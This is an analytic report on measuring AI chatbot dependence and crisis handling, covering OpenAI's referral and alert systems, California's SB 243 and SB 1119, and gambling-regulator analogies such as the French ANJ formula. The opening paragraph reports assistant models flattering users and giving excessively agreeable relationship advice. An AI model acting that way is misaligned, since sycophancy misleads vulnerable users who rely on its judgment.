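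Breaking the rate down by model version could show whether a change to the assistant helped. Anthropic found a difference between versions in its tests, where Opus 4.7 gave excessively agreeable relationship advice half as often as Opus 4.6 when both had to continue conversations in which earlier models had flattered the user. Companies should count each conversation under the model the user started with. OpenAI moves sensitive conversations to safer models, so those models would have the highest crisis rates if conversations were counted under the model that answered.

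Disclosures need a separate figure for the quality of replies, because an update may make crisis conversations less dangerous without making them rarer. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update reduced inadequate replies in real mental health conversations by 65%, but it did not publish the rate before or after. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI also published absolute scores from its tests, such as 91% compliance in conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it chose those conversations for their difficulty. Readers therefore cannot combine the scores with the prevalence figures to work out how many people in crisis received a bad reply.

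## Referrals and alerts, and the chatbot laws that make companies count them

When a user shows signs of crisis, a company can do more than give a safer reply. It can also show a hotline number, have an employee read the conversation, alert a parent or friend, or report the user to the police. These steps, called escalations, are easier to count than distress because the company takes them itself. From July 2027, a California law will require companies to report how often they refer users to crisis services.

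### What happens after a flag

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated systems search users' messages and behaviour for signs of danger. Trained reviewers read what the systems flag, along with the surrounding conversation. They can dismiss the case, refer it for deeper investigation or ban the user. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people, even if the user has not named a target, a method or a time.

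ChatGPT shows local crisis services to users who may harm themselves and encourages them to talk to a professional or someone they trust. A parent who has linked their account to a teenager's cannot read the teenager's conversations, but OpenAI may notify the parent by email, text message or push notification if its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress.

OpenAI extended these alerts to adults in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a user can nominate one adult, who has a week to accept. If automated systems later detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If the team agrees the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm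 came up, with advice on checking in but no transcript.

The feature is optional, and users can remove their contact at any time, so it may miss some of the people who most need it. Someone whose attachment to a chatbot has replaced all their other relationships may have nobody to nominate.

The same month, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A specially trained model writes them, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. If a user talks about suicide on Monday and asks an ordinary-sounding question about medicine on Thursday, a summary of Monday's conversation can inform ChatGPT's answer.

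### A rate for each step

To judge any of these steps, a reader needs to know how often the company took it and how often it could have. In the table, a crisis is real if a clinician would recognize it from the conversation, whether or not the company's classifier flagged it.

| Step | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Safer reply | Real crisis conversations in which the assistant replied as clinicians recommend | All real crisis conversations |
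| Hotline referral | Real crisis conversations in which the user saw a referral | All real crisis conversations |
| Human review | Flagged conversations that a reviewer read within an hour | All flagged conversations |
| Alert to a parent or trusted contact | Cases in which the company sent an alert | Cases that reviewers judged serious and in which the user had a linked parent or contact |
| Report to police | Cases that the company reported | Cases that it investigated for a risk to other people |

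The denominator for hotline referrals matters most. If a company divided referrals by the number of conversations its classifier flagged, it could report a referral rate of 100% even if the classifier missed half of all crises. The company therefore has to estimate the total number of real crises, including those the classifier missed.

A company can count the denominator exactly for reviews, alerts and police reports, because it consists of the company's own decisions. But those decisions can make the rates misleading, since a company whose reviewers judge very few cases serious could report a perfect alert rate by alerting a contact in each one.

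### Over 200 police referrals

OpenAI announced that it made over 200 referrals to the police from July to September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). ChatGPT has more than a billion users, so that is roughly one referral for every five million users. OpenAI did not disclose the figure for any earlier quarter, the countries involved, the number of arrests, or how many cases concerned a threat to a particular person.

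It did link to news reports about two cases. In one, OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI passed this to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Even a referral that leads to an arrest is not necessarily a confirmed case.

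Few people who depend on an assistant will ever threaten anyone, so this count has little bearing on dependence. Counts of alerts to parents and trusted contacts would be more relevant, but OpenAI's posts about those features don't include any. OpenAI can produce such figures, since its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation cases in the first half of 2026.

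OpenAI may disclose more in 2027, when it plans to start publishing a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due early that year, will cover July to December 2026. OpenAI has promised "relevant data" on violence prevention and other safety issues, but Rijo points out that it has not listed any statistics the report must contain.

### Why a referral count is ambiguous

Suppose an assistant has 10,000 real crisis conversations in a year. Its classifier catches 6,000 of them with no false alarms, and the assistant shows a hotline number in each. The next year the company reports 7,500 referrals.

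Distress may have risen by a quarter, in which case the classifier would have caught 7,500 of 12,500 crises and missed 5,000, up from 4,000 the year before. Or distress may have stayed the same while a better classifier caught 75% of crises, which would also produce 7,500 referrals but leave only 2,500 crises missed. The company might instead have lowered the threshold at which the classifier flags a conversation, which could add referrals for 300 people in crisis and 1,200 novelists, students and worried friends who were not in crisis. Referrals would again total 7,500, with 3,700 crises missed.

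OpenAI's safety summaries could cause a rise of this kind. If they help ChatGPT recognize crises that develop over several conversations, it will probably show more referrals from May 2026, even if its users are no more distressed than before.

A comparison between companies can mislead in the same way. Suppose that two companies each have 10 million users and report 9,000 referrals:

| | Company A | Company B |
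|---|---|---|
| Real crisis conversations | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Real crises with a referral | 8,500 | 8,000 |
| Referrals to people not in crisis | 500 | 1,000 |
| Referrals reported | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Real crises missed | 1,500 | 12,000 |
| Missed-case rate | 15% | 60% |

Company B misses eight times as many crises as company A. Dividing referrals by users doesn't help, because both companies have the same number of users.

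### Test conversations and take-up

An outside tester could send both assistants the same 500 scripted conversations in which a user reveals suicidal intent, and count how many end without a referral. This avoids searching through real conversations for the few missed crises. With 500 scripts, the result would usually fall within three percentage points of A's true rate and within about four of B's, which is easily enough to tell them apart.

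The test would also need harmless conversations, since an assistant could otherwise get a perfect score by showing everyone a hotline number. The tester should keep the scripts secret so that companies can't train their models on them. Scripted users may still express themselves more plainly than real ones, so the true missed-case rates could be higher.

OpenAI already runs similar tests, but for its May updates it reported how much the results improved instead of the rates themselves. When risk emerged across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. As with the October 2025 update, readers cannot work out from these figures how often the model still fails.

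OpenAI did publish absolute scores for the safety summaries, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. These scores cover summaries that the model wrote, so they presumably leave out any crisis for which it should have written one but did not.

A referral does little good if the user ignores it, so a company could report take-up, the share of people shown a hotline number who tapped to call or opened the link. This would undercount the people who sought help, because some might call from another phone or talk to a relative instead. Follow-up questions a few days later would catch some of those cases, although the people in the worst trouble may not answer. Take-up would also help explain changes in the number of referrals. If a company began showing the hotline number whenever anyone mentioned death, referrals would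 rise sharply and take-up would fall.

Companies should count people as well as referrals. Nine thousand referrals could mean that 9,000 people each saw one, or that 300 people each saw 30. A study of dependence should look more closely at the 300, because they may be turning to the assistant in every crisis without getting help elsewhere. A student who cannot choose a course without asking the assistant would not appear in any of these figures, because nothing she writes calls for a hotline referral.

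### California's SB 243

SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, is the first California law to require a count of referrals. Its text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in the state. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions.

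The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. It also excludes video game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice-activated speakers. The law probably covers ChatGPT, because people use it for company as well as work. But the definition depends on judgment. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), the think tank Future of Privacy Forum expects continuing uncertainty about general-purpose products. A company that makes a coding assistant could argue that it does not have to report at all.

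Operators must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 1, 2027, they must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. Each report must describe the operator's protocols and give the number of referral notifications in the preceding calendar year. The first reports should therefore cover 2026, so operators already need to be counting these notifications.

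Companies A and B would file the same number under this law. The law doesn't require a missed-case rate, a count of distinct users or any measure of take-up. It also doesn't specify whether a company should count referrals only in California or everywhere, and the two totals could differ enormously for a service with users around the world.

The report may not include identifiers or personal information about users. This rule is sensible because anyone can read the data online and a total count doesn't require personal details. But the law also limits the report to "only the information listed", which excludes harmless context such as the number of users. A company that wanted to supply that denominator would have to publish it elsewhere.

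SB 243 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", although they don't have to report the measurement. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the law defines neither "evidence-based" nor "suicidal ideation". Two companies could use quite different classifiers and thresholds and both comply.

The law may push the number of referrals up. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so a missed referral could be expensive, while an unnecessary one costs the company almost nothing. This gives companies a reason to lower the threshold for making a referral.

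### What the drafts would have required

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) analyzes the July 2025 version of SB 243, which would have produced different figures. That version would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation among users and how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide. It would also have required regular compliance audits by independent third parties, with each operator publishing a summary of the results. A coalition of trade organizations that included TechNet opposed the bill. Legislators removed the audits before it became law.

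If companies had reported detections as well as referrals, readers could have worked out how often a detected crisis led to a referral. The number of detections would still have left out crises the companies missed. An auditor could have estimated how many there were by reading a sample of unflagged conversations, but the draft required only an audit of compliance.

Dropping the count of times a chatbot raised the subject of suicide is a greater loss. That count would have helped show whether assistants introduce the idea or only respond to it, which a count of referrals cannot show. But the draft's version was crude, because it did not distinguish a chatbot that suggested suicide from one that asked a despairing user whether they were considering it, as counsellors often recommend. Companies could have lowered their figures by training their models not to ask.

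Another California bill would have given human reviewers a larger role. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have stopped a chatbot's output after a credible expression of crisis until a human moderator had reviewed the case. Operators would have reported on this each year to the Office of Suicide Prevention.

### Time limits for children under SB 1119

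California went further for children in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 1119. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the law, which from July 1, 2027 requires companion chatbots that admit under-18s to limit them by default to one hour in a single continuous session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. A company must measure how long each child uses its chatbot to enforce the limits, so it will have the data to report informative statistics, such as the share of children who reach the daily limit on at least 20 days a month or the share whose parents have raised that limit. Each company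 must publish a child safety policy describing its safeguards, but the policy doesn't have to include any such figures.

The law does not define a session. If the woman who wrote four messages in an evening were 15, she would exceed the one-hour limit if a session ended after an hour of inactivity, but not if it ended after 30 minutes. Companies have an incentive to choose the shorter cut-off, and published session figures would depend on that choice.

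SB 1119 will also affect the number of alerts. Its text gives companies some choice about alerting parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, although Lecher reports that they will have to do so. If a child faces a credible and imminent threat, the company must either notify a linked parent or offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line such as 988, the American suicide hotline. (If it knows that the child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable.) A company that relies on the hotline could therefore report far fewer parental alerts than a competitor without neglecting more children. The direct connection also helps with measurement, because the company could count how many children used it.

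SB 1119 brings back the audits that legislators removed from SB 243, but the public won't see the results. According to the official digest on CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), an independent auditor must certify each report under penalty of perjury. The state's Attorney General can obtain a copy for cause and must keep it confidential.

The version legislators considered in April was more open. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) describes a yearly public report summarizing each audit and a process for researchers to use anonymized, aggregated audit data. The digest of the final law mentions neither. Even the April version concerned compliance with child safety rules, so researchers might have learned whether a company's time limits worked but not how many children were dependent.

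### Other states

The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), by Gluck and Fryc of the Future of Privacy Forum, listed 16 enacted chatbot laws in 15 U.S. states by late August 2026, before Newsom signed SB 1119. It sorts their provisions into categories such as age checks, audits, crisis detection, and restrictions on designs that encourage people to stay. It has no category for statistics on time spent or dependence, which suggests that such requirements are rare or absent.

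New York's 2025 law requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect and address self-harm, and to remind users at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI. Connecticut's SB 5, which the governor has signed, requires similar reminders every three hours for everyone and every hour for minors. A company can carry out these safeguards without telling anyone how often it does so.

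The reminders could, however, provide a simple measure of heavy use. In New York, each reminder after the first marks roughly another three hours of continuing interaction. If a state asked companies how many users received at least three of these later reminders in a day, it would learn how many had talked to a chatbot for about nine hours or more, though the count would depend on what is treated as interrupting a session.

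A few states have considered broader reporting. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, February 2026) identified bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska that included public reporting on matters such as safety protocols and incidents. By late August, Arizona's governor had vetoed HB 2311, while Hawaii and Nebraska had enacted chatbot laws. Incident reports come closer to recording harm than protocol descriptions do. But ten reported incidents could mean ten harmed users or ten users who complained, and neither would show how common dependence is.

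### Regulators' demands for information

Regulators can also demand information from particular companies without waiting for an annual report. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they measure and monitor their chatbots' negative effects, especially on children, and how they make money from user engagement. The answers could include internal research on dependence as well as descriptions of safeguards, but they go to the FTC, and the public may wait a long time for a report. The FTC sent comparable orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024.

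In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent legal notices to four providers of AI companions asking how they protected children from sexually explicit conversations and from material about suicide and self-harm. A company could fully answer these questions about safeguards without disclosing how many children used its product for six hours a day.

China's internet regulator addressed dependence more directly in draft rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, intervene when someone showed extreme emotion or addiction, and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. The woman with the spinal injury might trigger that reminder twice a day. Assessing dependence is much closer to the right question, but under the draft companies would do it by monitoring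 everyone's conversations. Asking a sample of users about loss of control would require far less surveillance.

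## What gambling regulators learn from player accounts

Gambling regulators already work with the kind of records that AI assistant companies keep private. For six years, Britain's Gambling Commission published figures on long gambling sessions. France's regulator, the Autorité nationale des jeux (ANJ), receives the records themselves, and in May 2026 it published the formula it uses to score each player for signs of excessive gambling.

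### Britain's session figures

The Gambling Commission began collecting monthly data from the largest operators in 2020 to follow the market through the pandemic. The data include the length of online slots sessions. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) gives the latest figures, for January to March 2026. The average session lasted 15 minutes, and 8.9 million sessions, or 4.4% of the total, lasted more than an hour.

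The table compares that quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. The last two rows are calculated from the monthly totals in the Gambling Commission's *Gambling business data on gambling to March 2026 (published May 2026)* (2026), which cover about 70% of the online market. Takings are stakes minus winnings, so they roughly equal players' losses.

| Online slots, January to March | 2025 | 2026 |
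|---|---|---|
| Average session | 17 minutes | 15 minutes |
| All sessions | 172 million | 202 million |
| Sessions over an hour | 10.1 million | 8.9 million |
| Share of sessions over an hour | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Spins per session | 136 | 124 |
| Spins per active account per month | 1,717 | 1,739 |
| Takings per active account per month | £50.57 | £53.59 |

The Gambling Commission warns that some operators changed how they measure session length during the year, which affects the comparison of session figures. Those figures suggest that people were playing less intensely, but operators could produce the same pattern by counting a session as over after a shorter break in play. The last two rows do not depend on where a session ends, and both rose slightly.

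Players' behaviour may also have changed. A couple of operators had already told the Gambling Commission of new methods in April to June 2025, the quarter when Britain capped stakes on online slots at £5 a spin, or £2 for adults under 25. Outsiders therefore can't separate any effect of the cap on session length from the effect of the new methods. The operators could have solved this by reporting both the old and the new measure for a few quarters. An assistant company that changes its definition of a session should do the same.

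The share of long sessions can fall while their number rises, even when the definition stays the same. In October 2021, Britain banned features that speed up online slots, such as automatic spins. The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* compared the six months before and after the change, using data from a sample of operators. The share of sessions over an hour fell from 7.8% to 6.9%, but their number rose by about 6% because the total number of sessions grew from an average of 32.6 million a month to 39.2 million.

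The Gambling Commission concluded that the changes had probably reduced the intensity of play. Whether it was right depends on who played the extra sessions. If they came from people much like the existing players, about 3.1 million sessions a month would have been expected to last more than an hour. Only about 2.7 million did, so the new rules probably helped. If they came from newcomers who played briefly, the share of sessions longer than an hour would have fallen even if the rules had no effect. The report's figures on losses are easier to interpret because they count accounts rather than sessions. The proportion of accounts that lost more than £1,000 in a month fell from 1.9% to 1.7%.

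Session counts also don't show how many people are involved. The 8.9 million long sessions could belong to 8.9 million people, or to about 99,000 who had one every day.

The Commission also counted how often operators contacted customers about safer gambling, which rose by 32% in a year to 5.2 million contacts in the latest quarter. Most were automated, and direct contacts fell by 9%. The Commission explains that several operators had refined the algorithms they use to find markers of harm, which are patterns in account data that tend to accompany harm, such as repeated deposits within a few hours. As with the referrals that California will count, a rise in contacts may reflect a more sensitive algorithm instead of more people in trouble.

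### From totals to individual accounts

The May 2026 release was the last in the British series. Grewal (2026) explains in *Closing the chapter on COVID* that the data overlapped with the returns operators have had to file every quarter since July 2024, and that the Commission wanted to limit the burden on companies. The Commission now directs readers to its quarterly industry statistics. The series began as an emergency measure and was easy to stop, which is a reason to put any similar disclosure by assistant companies into law.

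The Gambling Commission plans to expand a more detailed collection called the Regular Feed of Operator Core Data. It once told someone who requested individual betting records that it did not yet receive any. According to the Commission's *Regular Feed of Operator Core Data (ROCD) (Pilot Project)*, operators in the pilot send one record per account for each day the account is active. Each record contains an encrypted customer number instead of a name. It also includes the customer's age band, the amounts they deposited and withdrew, the number of bets they placed on each type of product, and the tools they used to control their gambling.

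Daily totals for each customer let the Gambling Commission follow one person for months, which it could not do with session totals. The Commission's *Making better use of operator data* presents daily totals as a way to judge the effects of policy without collecting every transaction. However, a daily total hides what happened within the day. A player who deposits £300 once looks the same as one who deposits £100, loses it, and deposits £100 twice more before midnight.

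Operators must report in the feed how many marketing contacts they made with each customer, so the Commission can see whether they were marketing to people who had just tried to limit their gambling. An assistant company could usefully do the same by counting the notifications it sent to users who had set quiet hours or turned on break reminders.

### How the French formula works

French law requires gambling operators to identify customers whose gambling is excessive or pathological, and to help them moderate it. The regulator, the ANJ, can check this because operators continuously send it the data from every player account. That includes accounts with FDJ and PMU, which hold monopolies on parts of the lottery and horse-betting markets.

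The formula in the ANJ's *Décision n° 2026-118 du 19 mai 2026* (2026) uses six months of play and 23 indicators, grouped into five families. Each family produces a score that normally lies between 0 and 100.

| Family | Number of indicators | What they cover | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 6 | Deposits, losses, chasing, cancelled withdrawals | 10 |
| Frequency | 3 | Days and hours with some play | 1 |
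| Activity | 4 | Number, size and variety of bets | 1 |
| Limits | 5 | Changes to limits that players set for themselves | 1 |
| Account history | 5 | Self-exclusion, opening several accounts | 3 |

Gamblers chase when they keep playing to win back what they have lost. The formula looks for this in every run of three consecutive deposits, using the time in hours between the first and the third:

chasing points = 2 × (1 − hours ÷ 24)

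A run of three deposits that spans six hours scores 2 × (1 − 6/24) = 1.5 points. A run that spans 12 hours scores 1, and one that spans a full day or more scores nothing. Runs can overlap, so a person who deposits at noon, 3 p.m., 6 p.m. and 9 p.m. has two six-hour runs and scores 3.

The usual way to count chasing is to look for three deposits within 12 hours. A difference of a few minutes can then decide whether an episode counts, which the sliding scale avoids. The ANJ also treats deposits less than five minutes apart, with no play in between, as a single deposit, so that someone who empties several prepaid cards into an account doesn't appear to be chasing.

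The ANJ doesn't know what players earn, so it cannot tell directly whether they can afford their losses. Instead, it divides each player's loss by their average deposit to get a number of "lost deposits". It then combines three of the money indicators:

deposit score = √(deposits + 2 × chasing points + 3 × lost deposits)

Suppose one player loses €1,000 through 50 deposits of €20, and another loses €1,000 through ten deposits of €100. Leaving chasing aside, the first scores √(50 + 150), or about 14, and the second √(10 + 30), or about 6. The difference makes sense if people deposit roughly what they can spare, because the first player has then gone back for more 50 times. But an operator could also lower its customers' scores by raising its minimum deposit, without reducing their losses.

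To measure frequency, the ANJ divides the day into 24 one-hour slots and counts those in which the person played. It chose slots because a bet on a football match has no duration to measure. The formula subtracts one from each day's count and squares the result, so play in two slots adds 1 and play in five adds 16. Someone who keeps returning all day therefore scores far higher than someone who bets continuously for an hour.

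This would be a better measure for assistants than total minutes. The student who consults an assistant in a dozen short visits might be active in 12 slots, which would add 121 for the day. The novelist who works for six hours without a break would be active in six or seven slots and add at most 36. The student would rank above the novelist, although the novelist uses the assistant for 18 times as long.

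A second frequency indicator rises steeply as a person approaches daily play. Over 181 days, someone who plays every day gets about 18 points, and someone who plays every other day gets about 2. Someone who opened an account a month ago and has played every day since gets only 3, because the ANJ considers one month of daily play less worrying than six months.

The fourth family is the closest counterpart to the signs of lost control in an assistant's logs. Suppose a poker player raises their weekly stake limit from €20 to €50. If they have staked the full €50 by the end of the day after the new limit takes effect, the formula adds one point. If they have staked €30, it adds a third of a point, because they have used a third of the increase. It adds more if they were close to the old limit when they asked for the increase.

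The ANJ found that changes to limits do little on their own to predict whether someone gambles excessively. They are useful mainly for players already near the borderline. People may raise a limit because they set it carelessly, and many people in trouble never set one. Similarly, when users of an AI assistant ignore their own quiet hours, that may do little on its own to predict pathological reliance.

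Account history includes self-exclusion, in which a player asks an operator to bar them for a period. It also includes closing an account and opening another, which may mean that a decision to stop did not last. The ANJ gives this family of indicators a weight of 3 because it adds information that the others lack. Self-excluded players cannot bet, so their other scores tend to fall just when they have admitted to a problem.

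The formula then combines the five scores:

total = (10 × money + frequency + activity + limits + 3 × account history) ÷ 10

A player with a total of 24 or more counts as excessive. Take an invented player who scores 18 for money, 20 for frequency, 25 for activity and 10 for limits, with no account history. Their total is 23.5, just below the line. If they had also barred themselves for 30 days, the account history score would be about 18, which adds 5.4 and takes them to 28.9. (A small correction for the days on which they could not play would raise the total slightly further.)

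Heavy play alone can't put anyone over the threshold, because someone who scored 100 for frequency and zero for the other families would total only 10. The ANJ kept the weight for activity low partly to avoid giving high scores to professional poker players, who place huge numbers of bets as a job. The translator who works with an AI assistant all day is a similar case.

### 600,000 players against 89,000

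In its first results, for the second half of 2025, the formula identified 600,000 players as very likely to be problem gamblers, which the ANJ (2026) gives as 8.7% of registered players. Operators had identified only 89,000 in 2025, up from 31,000 the year before.

The ANJ sorts players into four categories: recreational, moderate-risk, excessive and clearly excessive. About 300,000 of the 600,000 are in the last category, and the ANJ expects operators to identify them first. Operators would have missed about seven in ten of these players even if everyone they found was clearly excessive.

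The 600,000 players accounted for €1.2 billion of operators' takings, or 60% of the total, which gives operators a strong financial reason not to identify them. The 60% is partly a product of the method, however, because the formula gives most of its weight to deposits and losses. Any group selected largely by how much its members lose will account for a large share of takings. The ANJ also reports that both the number of such players and their share of takings have risen since 2023. That trend is harder to attribute to the method, if the ANJ used the same formula throughout.

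The ANJ cautions that the formula is not designed to count problem gamblers exactly or to estimate prevalence as a population survey would. Classification errors could change the estimate considerably. If the formula caught 80% of problem gamblers and wrongly flagged 2% of everyone else, a flagged share of 8.7% would imply a true share of 8.6%. If it wrongly flagged 5% instead, the true share would be 4.9%, or about 340,000 people. The formula also scores each person separately at each operator, so someone who gambles on three sites might count more than once or stay below 24 on all three.

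The gap between 600,000 and 89,000 is so wide that such errors can't easily explain it. The ANJ mainly needs the formula to make this comparison for each operator. In 2027, it will compare the number of excessive players each operator reports with the number the formula finds among the same customers. An operator that reports few cases will then no longer be able to explain this just by saying it has few.

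### How well accounts predict answers

The ANJ validated its formula against the Canadian Problem Gambling Index, under the supervision of a committee of four researchers. The index scores people on nine questions about the past year, such as whether they bet more than they could afford to lose and whether gambling harmed their health. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more conventionally indicates problem gambling. Money was the best predictor among the five families. Frequency also predicted well, but it improved the prediction only modestly because players who scored high for it usually scored high for money too.

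The ANJ published the formula without its error rates, which it intends to release separately. Earlier research suggests they may be high. In *Tracking online poker problem gamblers with player account-based gambling data only* (2016), Amandine Luquiens, who later sat on the ANJ's committee, and her colleagues compared the accounts of 14,261 customers of a French poker site with their answers to the Canadian questions. About 18% of the customers had a gambling problem by the study's cut-off. The best model caught 80% of them but also flagged half of the players without a problem, so only about 26% of the people it flagged had one.

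The French formula may do better because it covers more kinds of gambling and more indicators. But the poker study's model was wrong about three-quarters of the people it flagged, even though the study had advantages an assistant company would lack, including exact records of losses and an established questionnaire. A first attempt with chat logs probably won't be more accurate than the poker model.

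Researchers can do this kind of work only if a company grants them access to its data or a law requires it. Massachusetts's 2011 casino law requires casinos to supply the data that their loyalty cards and other tracking systems collect. Names, addresses and bank details are removed before qualified researchers can use the data. The data still include each player's age, gender and region, as well as how often, how long and how fast they play and how much they bet. One of the law's stated purposes for the data is to study how gambling addiction develops.

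An equivalent law for assistants would let outsiders study persistence, rising use and nights without a long break, which they can now study only in small donated samples. The law wouldn't be enough to identify dependence, because researchers can't question people whose names they don't have. It would also have to require the company to invite a random sample of users to answer a questionnaire, and to attach the answers to their records before removing the names.

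### An operator fined over 29 players

AI assistant companies could object that a regulator cannot hold them to a standard for dependence when nobody has defined the condition. A French gambling operator already made this argument in the ANJ's *Affaire n° 2026/031* (2026). The company, whose name the regulator withheld, argued that it could not have failed in a duty to identify excessive or pathological gambling because French law does not define it.

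The ANJ's sanctions committee rejected this in July 2026. The law leaves the details to a framework that the health minister issued in 2021, which describes the duty as detecting a manifest loss of control or a marked level of risk. The framework also lists signals for operators to use, including time spent, losses, attempts to win money back, and use of limits and self-exclusion. The committee found this clear enough to enforce. Following the list was not a defense for the operator either, because the signals are only examples and operators must use whatever means are appropriate.

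Investigators had looked at 30 of the company's customers over six months from October 2023. The committee found that the company had misjudged 29 of them. It had not identified six as at risk, and had placed the other 23 at too low a risk level. Some received only automated emails, and 24 of the 30 kept receiving bonuses and other benefits, worth €43,966 in all. The committee fined the company €500,000, although the official who prepared the case had proposed €150,000.

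The committee rejected one of the ANJ's important arguments, that failures in nearly all of the 30 cases proved a structural failure across the company. The ANJ's investigators had scored every customer with an earlier formula and picked the 30 with the highest scores. The committee held that these extreme cases could not show how the company treated excessive gamblers in general, especially as the ANJ had not compared them with other high scorers or with the players the company had identified. The company said it had identified and helped 5,135 excessive gamblers during the period, and more than 30,000 after improving its methods.

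The committee's reasoning also applies to AI assistants. Chat logs from people who came to harm can show that a company failed those people, and in France similar evidence from gambling accounts was enough for a fine. But the logs can't show how often the company fails its users. To measure that, a regulator of assistants would need a random sample of users with signs of dependence, just as the ANJ would have needed a random sample of everyone above its threshold.

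### Where the comparison with assistants breaks down

Gambling operators have a record of the most obvious harm to their customers, because the money customers lose is paid to them. AI assistant companies have no such record of harms like lost sleep or weakened judgment. Payments don't reveal heavy use either, because many users pay nothing and a flat monthly subscription costs the same whether someone uses the assistant for five minutes a day or five hours.

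Time spent with an AI assistant cannot simply replace money lost gambling as a measure of harm. People who gamble for longer usually lose more, because operators set most games so that players lose on average, but a programmer who spends longer with an assistant may earn more. This difference also weakens the case for applying the French results on frequency to AI assistants, since frequency may predict problem gambling only because people who gamble at all hours also lose more.

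The best substitute for losses is probably users' own reports of problems caused by their use, such as missed work or dropped friends. A company can collect these reports only from a sample of users, so it could estimate how many users are in trouble but not which ones. For individual accounts, it could borrow the idea behind lost deposits and compare people's use with their own habits. For example, a four-hour overnight break from the assistant is a stronger sign of a problem in someone who usually takes nine hours than in the parent of a newborn.

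Gambling researchers also have a broadly accepted questionnaire, which gives the ANJ a basis for setting its threshold at 24. A company could publish an equally detailed formula for assistants, but it would have no good way to choose the threshold. If researchers tuned the formula to match existing scales of chatbot dependence, it would mostly identify enthusiasts.

Until a better scale exists, researchers could ask separate questions about failed attempts to cut down and about serious harm. Clinicians could interview some respondents without seeing their answers, to check that the questions identify the right people. This would take perhaps a year or two and is by far the easiest gap to fill. Even for gambling, the Canadian index cannot conclusively identify who has a problem, because it also relies on people to report their problems honestly.

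The last advantage is legal. Operators need a licence to take bets in France, and licence holders must record every bet in a digital vault that the ANJ can read. The sanctions committee can fine an operator up to 5% of its turnover, or suspend or withdraw its licence. Companies in the United States and Europe don't need a licence to offer an assistant, so regulators there depend on narrower powers, such as California's reporting law and the FTC's orders.

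A law could close much of this gap without creating licences. It could require companies whose assistants have more than, say, a million users to report specified statistics, and let a regulator audit and fine them. Copying the French vault would be a mistake, however, because a chat log may contain things a person has told no one else, while a record of a bet contains little more than a time, an event and an amount. The company could instead calculate the scores on its own systems and hand over only the totals, and an auditor could check the calculation.

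The French comparison of operators' reports with an independent count could work for assistants even with rough figures. A survey might suggest that one user in 1,000 is pathologically dependent, while the company has offered help to one in 20,000. Even if the survey overstated the rate fivefold, the company would have offered help to at most a quarter of dependent users.

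## What social media companies have been made to disclose

Social media companies don't need a licence to operate, so legislators have had to pass laws to get their usage figures. A Minnesota law requires a percentile table of usage, much like one an AI assistant company could publish.

### Minnesota's eight percentiles

The Minnesota Legislature's *325M.33 Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) requires platforms to post statistics on each type of engagement, including messages, posts, reactions and time spent, for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th, 90th, 95th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles of all account holders. Platforms must also post the same percentiles for notifications, per day and for each hour between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m.

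State representative Zack Stephenson introduced the bill, and Ravi Iyer, a former research manager at Facebook, helped design it. Iyer explained why in The Boston Globe's *The surgeon general has new social media guidelines*. He had helped produce dozens of internal reports on Facebook's news feed, and he wrote that the company kept favouring engagement despite evidence that this often exposed people to more harassment, misinformation and graphic content. He thought companies would protect children only if the law forced them to.

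*Bill Summary H.F. 4400* (Hopkins, 2024) traces the bill's concern with very active users to a report by the state's attorney general, which warned that a small minority of accounts can dominate or distort discussion. An early version of the bill would have capped those accounts' activity. The concern had little to do with dependence, but the same usage percentiles would pick out both prolific harassers and people who cannot stop scrolling.

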